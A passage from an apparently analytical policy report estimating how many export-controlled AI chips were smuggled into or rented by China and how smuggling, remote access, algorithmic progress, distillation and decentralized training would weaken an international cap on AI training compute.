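Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, then reduces every figure by about 20% for reporting errors. To account for unnoticed smuggling, it assumes that about 25% of diverted compute is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%, though a note in the same report gives the top of the range as 60%.

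A rough version of this calculation takes the middle of each range. That leaves about 190,000 H100e, or 152,000 after the discount for reporting errors. Dividing by the detection rate gives:

152,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The estimate would be 190,000 with 80% detection and 1.5 million with 10%. Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs, has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the spread therefore comes from the detection rate, which is little better than a guess. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%), because catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier shipments.

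The other half of the estimate is based on dealers in China, who can be found by reporters because they sell the chips legally there and advertise. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20 and, according to the *Financial Times*, smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

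The two medians are fairly close, but this is only weak evidence that they are right. The ranges are wide enough to overlap even if one method were badly wrong, and both estimates use some of the same cases.

Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added an estimate for 2025. The table gives the central figures in H100e.

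| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI converts it | 103,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and counted every chip as an H100, while Epoch AI adjusted for some of them being older A100s. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's yearly figures are medians, so they don't add up exactly to its total.

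These estimates are also not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the dealers from CNAS. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public.

The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, and the other two stop at the end of 2025. If smugglers had kept up the 2025 pace, the total would now be about 1.1 million H100e. But investigators have broken up several large operations since then, and Epoch AI thinks this may have reduced smuggling.

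### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, an American company that makes AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China from around October 2023. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Another, the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

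Sun's plea is good evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to a company that prosecutors describe as a go-between. The indictment explicitly places $510 million worth of them, from April and May 2025, in China. It also alleges that most of the others went there, on the grounds that the go-between couldn't have stored or used so many. At the average price in Epoch AI's figures, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100e.

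The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the go-between long before the public heard of the case. But if the indictment is right, the scheme had by then run for many months and had grown.

Supermicro is the largest of several cases. Federal authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and called this an "extremely strong track record". The number of prosecutions is weak evidence of how much smuggling they prevent, since nobody knows how many cases investigators missed.

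### Megaspeed and slow enforcement

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a much less certain case. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, at a cost of at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so would amount to about 111,000 H100e. Some of them could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia hadn't inspected, so the gap doesn't prove that any went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department has confirmed a criminal investigation but didn't mention any charges in its November 17 statement.

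The authorities moved slowly. According to the same statement, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore had opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases.

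Commerce could have acted faster by blacklisting Megaspeed or by sending Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which makes a supplier get a license before shipping to a named customer. Nvidia says the department did neither, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Investigators may have held back to avoid alerting a suspect. But if Nvidia is right, it remained free to ship to Megaspeed for months after the government became suspicious. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has told Lutnick to preserve the department's records and has asked for a list of the letters it sent.

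Nvidia also had warnings about Megaspeed. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Jensen Huang told the committee on December 3, 2026, that he had learned of the government's investigation in 2024. He said Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips. Senators also questioned him about his personal relationship with Alice Huang, who isn't related to him and has since left Megaspeed.

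Jensen Huang's account of chip smuggling changed between 2025 and the hearing. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In a closed interview on December 1, 2026, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority. He also said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed hadn't diverted chips to China. Two days later, at the hearing, he told the senators: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He attributed the "leakages" to a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026).

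His admission matters politically, but it adds nothing to the estimates because, by the House committee's account, he couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. A government register combined with location checks might have shown much earlier which chips were missing.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer that can't buy restricted chips may still be able to use them by sending its code and data to a data center in Malaysia, running the job there and downloading the result. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its smuggling estimate because the chips never enter China and the arrangement was generally legal.

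ChinaTalk tried to count everything, and found that remote access was probably the largest source of all.

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
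| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A second ChinaTalk writer instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two writers compared results only after both had finished. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude.

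As another check, a comment on the article cites a speech in which a Chinese official said the country's AI compute had reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second). If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk finds inside China. The total would be only about 0.8 million if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

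The figure for remote access is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known project, including a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It added ranges for Chinese customers of American, European and other Asian data centers, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

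The million H100e are scattered over many sites, so a Chinese developer could train a large model at one of the big ones but couldn't easily combine them all. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this compute for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that reason seems wrong. Training needs very fast links among the chips in a cluster, but the developer can be on another continent, as a commenter on the article also points out.

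Rented chips are also easier to control than smuggled ones. The operator knows which account is using them and can close it, and the data center is in a country that may cooperate with the American government. Once a smuggled chip is in a Chinese data center, neither Nvidia nor the American government can do much about it. If Chinese developers are going to use American hardware equivalent to a million H100s anyway, a government that wants to monitor them should prefer that they rent it.

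### The rule of November 2026

For years, American law did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Singapore could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could ship to that company without a license.

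A new rule closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Department thinks these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

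The other change applies worldwide. Sellers need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800:

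12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Because newer chips are faster, only about 300 Blackwells would reach the limit.

At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days and just under 10²⁵ in a year. They would need four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, so customers who rent less than the threshold stay well short of the frontier. They could still train quite capable models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. That would take the 760 chips about four months. They could reach 10²³ FLOP, the revoked American order's threshold for biological models, in four days.

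The threshold applies to all such customers at a data center combined, and "linked" data centers that share work as a single system count together. Providers would need about 1,350 separate sites to stay within the threshold while supplying the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies now use remotely. The rule should therefore greatly reduce remote access if Commerce enforces it and refuses most licenses.

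Enforcement will be difficult, though, because the rule depends on what the seller knows, and a Chinese company can rent through a firm whose ownership is hard to trace. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips, since it would soon fall behind without new ones, but weak for an operator that has all the chips it needs.

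The rule also seems to exclude data centers inside the United States, since a chip that stays there is never exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as arrangements "involving data centers in third countries".

Congress could clarify the law on remote access, which would help because the Bureau told companies for years that remote access was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable". ChinaTalk supports the Remote Access Security Act, a bill aimed at foreign rivals' use of American chips through the cloud, as one way to identify the customers. It also supports a "know your customer" rule, like the ones that make banks check who their clients are. The Biden administration proposed such a rule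 for cloud companies in January 2024.

Restricting rental could also increase smuggling. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI think the block on H20 sales in 2025 gave Chinese firms more reason to buy on the gray market. Customers who lose access to a data center in Johor will have the same reason, and some will probably turn to smugglers.

### What the leaks are worth in a race

China would have had about 1.36 million H100e without smuggling or remote access, 2.02 million with smuggled chips, and 3.05 million with both, based on Epoch AI's figures for smuggling and ChinaTalk's for everything else. Together, smuggling and remote access multiply China's compute by about 2.2.

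Training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year. If Chinese developers' training runs grew in proportion to their total compute, smuggling would give them about three months of progress at that rate, and smuggling and cloud rental together would give them about six. The seven-month gap between Chinese and American models might therefore be nearly twice as long if the controls stopped both. This estimate is rough, because developers short of compute could serve fewer users and keep their training runs large.

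Smuggled chips may be more useful for training than their number suggests, because they run Nvidia's software, which developers know well, whereas DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips. But Nvidia won't repair smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it's unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running. Many also arrived in small lots; one dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

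Even with smuggling and cloud rental, China had only about 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, too little to overtake the United States. The controls still hold China back, and they raise the price of restricted chips, since smuggled ones can sell for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Leaks of this size considerably weaken a policy meant to keep a rival behind, but they don't defeat its purpose.

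Terrorists and criminals hardly need the leaks, because neither export controls nor the new rule would stop them from renting a server to run an open-weight model. Smuggling affects misuse mostly indirectly, when a Chinese developer trains a model on smuggled chips and publishes the weights.

### What a leak does to a cap

A cap on training compute is much more sensitive to leaks than a race is. Suppose that someone gathered a tenth of Epoch AI's median, or 66,000 H100e, in one place and ran them for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40% utilization. With an H100 performing about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, the total would be:

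66,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is six times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly half of what Grok 4 took, and 230 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A tenth of the median is only about 0.3% of the world's compute, less than Epoch AI attributes to either the Supermicro or the Megaspeed case alone. The servers that the Supermicro indictment explicitly places in China would be enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

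How much leakage would defeat a cap depends on how high the cap is. The table shows how many smuggled chips it would take to reach various caps in 100 days. The prices assume 1.5 to 2 times the average manufacturer's price in the Supermicro case and exclude the building and electricity.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100e needed | Share of the median smuggled stock | Gray-market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.04% | $8–10 million |
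| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.4% | $80–100 million |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 4.4% | $0.8–1 billion |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 44% | $8–10 billion |

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could hold despite a lot of smuggling, because breaking it would take nearly half of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, in a single cluster that would be hard to hide. A few dozen servers could be enough to break a cap of 10²⁴, though that cap would be much safer if it held. Governments would have to either accept a limit that may be too high or enforce a lower one far more effectively than export controls have ever been enforced.

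Smugglers who evade export controls today might not be able to evade a treaty. China's government has no reason to look for smuggled Nvidia chips now, because it wants its developers to have compute. If China had signed a cap and meant to keep it, its police could search for hidden clusters, and the dealers who now advertise openly would have to hide. The number of chips outside anyone's control might then be far smaller than 660,000 H100e.

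If China signed an agreement and meant to cheat, smuggled chips would be ideal, because no sales record connects them to their owners. The width of Epoch AI's range would then matter more than its midpoint, because an American inspector couldn't easily tell whether China held 290,000 smuggled H100e or 1.6 million. The difference of 1.3 million is more than all of Colossus 2 and could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If China held the high figure, it could declare the low one, open every declared site to inspection and still have enough hardware for a training run larger than any publicly estimated so far.

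## How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability, so they weaken a cap on training compute even if nobody evades it through smuggling or cloud rental. Many of the gains credited to algorithms come from better training data.

### How long a cap lasts

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes *C* FLOP today, that the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, and that every developer obeys a cap of *K* FLOP. After *t* years the requirement is *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ. The cap stops holding the capability back once the requirement has fallen to *K*, which takes

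*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *K*) ÷ ln(*g*) years

If the capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴, the requirement has to fall 100-fold. That takes about 4.2 years if the requirement falls 3-fold each year (*g* = 3), and two years if it falls 10-fold each year (*g* = 10).

Stricter caps gain little extra time. Lowering the cap tenfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, adds only 2.1 years at *g* = 3, or one year at *g* = 10. To hold a capability back for good, governments would have to divide the cap by *g* every year, and they would soon be regulating very small clusters. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and such a group can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. That would be enough for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today after about 5.7 years at *g* = 3, or 2.7 years at *g* = 10. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible at some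 point, for instance if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

Better algorithms also make a fixed limit harder for inspectors to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model on about 1,000 H100s in 2024, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters to detect the same activity.

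### How fast the requirement falls

To estimate *g*, researchers need each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its ability. The simplest method is to pick a test score and track how fast the least compute any model had used to reach it fell over time. Some researchers instead fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Both methods have little data to work with, because developers seldom publish their training compute and most tests become too easy within a few years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay, shows how wrong the resulting estimates can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. An estimate based on those two models alone would be a fivefold gain in a month, or about 240-million-fold in a year.

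For some time, the standard estimate was that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. It came from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analyzed 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That analysis covered only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold a year.

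Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many different tests on a common scale and estimates sixfold progress a year, though the figure ranges from no progress to 50-fold depending on the family of models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases the figure in its title on a weighted average across ability levels, but the median level gives 16-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running models and finds threefold progress after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

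| Estimate | *g* | Range | Time a 10²⁴ cap holds back a 10²⁶ capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Not given | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | Not given | 1.1 years |

MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone else has already reached. That is close to what the formula needs, but followers catch up partly by learning from the leaders' models. If everyone obeyed a cap, nobody would be building stronger models to learn from, so 60 is probably too high. The threefold estimate may well be too low, because it leaves out most of the progress in the later stages of training. A range of 3 to 10 seems reasonable for planning, but a government that expected 3 and got 10 would have less than half the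 time it expected.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Tenfold progress each year is hard to reconcile with how models have changed. The Epoch AI essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, the newer design should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. The essay attributes much of the gain to better data, including text written by other models. It also suggests that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs.

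The best evidence for this second explanation comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, added up to less than a tenfold gain at that size.

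Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as the performance target rose, and extending the trend gives an advantage in the hundreds at the scale of 2023's models. A second change, in how developers divide compute between adding parameters and training on more text, also helps mainly in large runs. Together the two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

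The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the conclusion about large models depends on extrapolating the results across about five orders of magnitude. But there is tentative evidence of the same pattern in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), where some innovations made the smallest models worse than the baseline design but roughly matched it as the models grew.

If this is right, people with few chips have gained much less from a decade of research than the headline rates imply. A cap would also last longer, because part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, which a cap forbids. Epoch AI calculates that the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply an efficiency gain of only 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold back a capability that initially needs 10²⁶ FLOP for 5.7 years. But the growth rate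 is probably too low, because it mostly leaves out better data and later-stage training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies measurements of efficiency at several scales as the missing evidence.

Even a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is far above the scale of these experiments. A developer working just below that cap would already get most of the benefit of the Transformer, whose design is public.

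### Why the leaders get there first

Efficiency helps everyone, including those who already have the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware cut the cost of training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model.

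Suppose a leader can train with 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵, and algorithms become *g* = 10 times more efficient each year. In two years the follower will reach the leader's present level. By then the leader's 10²⁷ FLOP will achieve what 10²⁹ would today, so the leader will still be ahead by a factor of 100 in effective compute (FLOP multiplied by efficiency), or by more if it has bought more chips.

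Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in models from developers with a lot of compute, and then spread. This seems right for general-purpose systems, though small biological models may be an exception. A group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute would follow about four years later at *g* = 10 and more than eight years later at *g* = 3. The leader's continuing advantage is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who wants to make a pathogen needs only a certain level of ability, even if a company elsewhere has a much better model.

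A low cap that applied to everyone would change this order. If nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 290 H100s for 100 days, the biggest companies would lose their head start. A dangerous capability would arrive later than without the cap, but it would come within reach of every developer who could afford a run at the cap, and many might reach it at nearly the same time. Governments that chose a low cap would therefore need to monitor the runs below it too.

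### Learning from a stronger model

A developer behind the leaders can save compute by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this lets a developer approach the leaders' general ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics.

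The distillation itself can be remarkably cheap. By Epoch AI's account, about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the training formula gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do this in about a day and a half. But the student must already be a capable model, and training it to that point takes far more compute. Smaller students also learn less. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

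Chinese developers distill American models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleged that six Chinese companies have made distillation the core of their strategy, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

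The agencies say this made development much faster and cheaper, but their summary doesn't say by how much. They also list GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because both were public by January of that year. They may mean later versions. The general pattern is well supported, since Anthropic traced accounts to particular researchers, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

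Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting and using so much data takes advanced chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and the argument is only partly convincing. Chips limit the quality of the base model that a competitor can build and how much further training it can do, but the distillation step needs few of them. Leading developers could do more to prevent distillation by monitoring their customers or keeping their best models private.

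Distillation mostly helps developers who are behind catch up, so it would not by itself push AI capabilities past a cap. But if people could still use models trained before the cap, they could distill those models into smaller, permitted ones.

### From the frontier to a gaming computer

Open-weight models let people skip the training. The best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of general ability. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). General tests can't show whether it had also caught up in hacking.

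Many of these models still need a server, but smaller ones soon follow. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of six to 12 months earlier, though the lag may be somewhat longer in everyday use. A cap on training could not restrict the owner of such a chip, who is only running a model that somebody else trained.

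### Whether a cap slows research too

The formula assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate under a cap. They might not, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute the original researchers used for each of 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and one machine with eight chips much weaker than today's. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

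The published experiments leave out failed attempts and much of the later work of showing that an idea holds up in large models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites people in the industry who say that many ideas that do well in small tests scale poorly. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, which they would be unlikely to do if small tests were enough. The compute used to develop innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap near that level could then slow research. But researchers short of chips would use them more carefully and might look for methods that need fewer.

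How much this matters depends on how closely progress follows research compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of an agreement to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If the same held for algorithms, cutting research compute 100-fold would slow their progress to a tenth of its pace, and a cap that would have lasted two years would last 20. The paper doesn't measure this relationship, and how far compute limits frontier research isn't publicly known.

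But a cap on individual training runs wouldn't cut research compute by nearly that much. At a third of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP every 23 minutes. Companies that could no longer do giant runs might use the idle chips for thousands of permitted experiments, and research could even speed up for a while. To slow research reliably, governments would have to limit total research compute or restrict the research itself. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be much harder to enforce once AI systems could do most of the research themselves, since those systems could run on chips approved for inference.

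### The jump when a cap ends

Some critics worry that the progress a cap holds back will happen all at once when the cap ends. Companies may keep buying chips to serve their customers while the cap holds, and can then use all of them for training.

Suppose the largest feasible run today is 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap of 10²⁶ lasts three years, and the largest feasible run grows 2.5-fold a year along with the stock of chips. When the cap ends, a developer could use about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 156 times the cap. Normally, training compute grows about fivefold a year, so with *g* at 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The first big run after the cap would therefore bring nearly two years of ordinary progress at once.

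Most algorithmic progress wouldn't add to this jump, because developers would already be using it in models below the cap. The exception is any method that works only at large scale, which nobody could have tested. But if governments cut the cap to a third of its level each year to keep capabilities constant, the jump would include the algorithmic progress as well. It would then be about 4,200-fold, equal to about three years of ordinary progress.

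A jump of this kind doesn't make the cap pointless. Without a cap, developers would have had at least as many chips by then, and probably algorithms at least as good, so the models that follow the jump would be no more capable than the ones they would have built anyway. The harm would come from the jump being sudden, because developers would skip the intermediate models that might have revealed a problem while it was still small. Each state would also have a strong reason to leave an agreement before the others, since the first to leave could gain years of progress in a few months.

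Governments can reduce the jump by raising the cap gradually. If they tripled it every three months, the 156-fold increase would take more than a year, leaving time to test models at each stage. This works only if governments choose to lift the cap. If an agreement collapses, nobody will control the increases, so a safer cap would also limit how many chips companies can accumulate.

### Time to adapt

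If a cap's main effect is delay, its value depends on what people do in the meantime. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can stockpile protective equipment, prepare to produce vaccines quickly, and help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security.

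Toner, a specialist in AI policy, objects to policies that try to keep a dangerous ability scarce forever. Toner compares them to nuclear controls in an imaginary world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner is more hopeful about controls aimed only at the frontier. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce how many groups can build the largest clusters.

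Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also work to reduce the harm from capabilities that have spread. But the buffer may be very short. Under the formula, it would take years before a small group could train a frontier model from scratch, but an open-weight release can end the wait within months. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that danger had begun. If open-weight models lag by the usual amount in biology, that buffer has already ended.

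Toner recommends lengthening the buffer by delaying some releases and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. A cap on training could also help by slowing the frontier while defenders kept working, but developers could undo much of that benefit by publishing the weights of models they had already trained. Toner limits the argument to misuse because people have long experience adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

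## Training one model on scattered computers

Better algorithms let developers use fewer chips, and other research is letting them place those chips farther apart. Spreading chips out is a separate threat to hardware control because inspectors expect to find a large training run inside a large building.

### Why the chips usually sit together

The simplest way to divide up a training run is to give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the text. After each batch, every group calculates how it would change each parameter. The groups then average their changes, which keeps the copies identical, and start the next batch. They may exchange changes several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

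Slow connections make this impractical. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in all, and training it took about 235,000 updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long the training would take if the chips had only a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits per second. The chips would need about eight days to share each update and about 5,000 years to finish the run.

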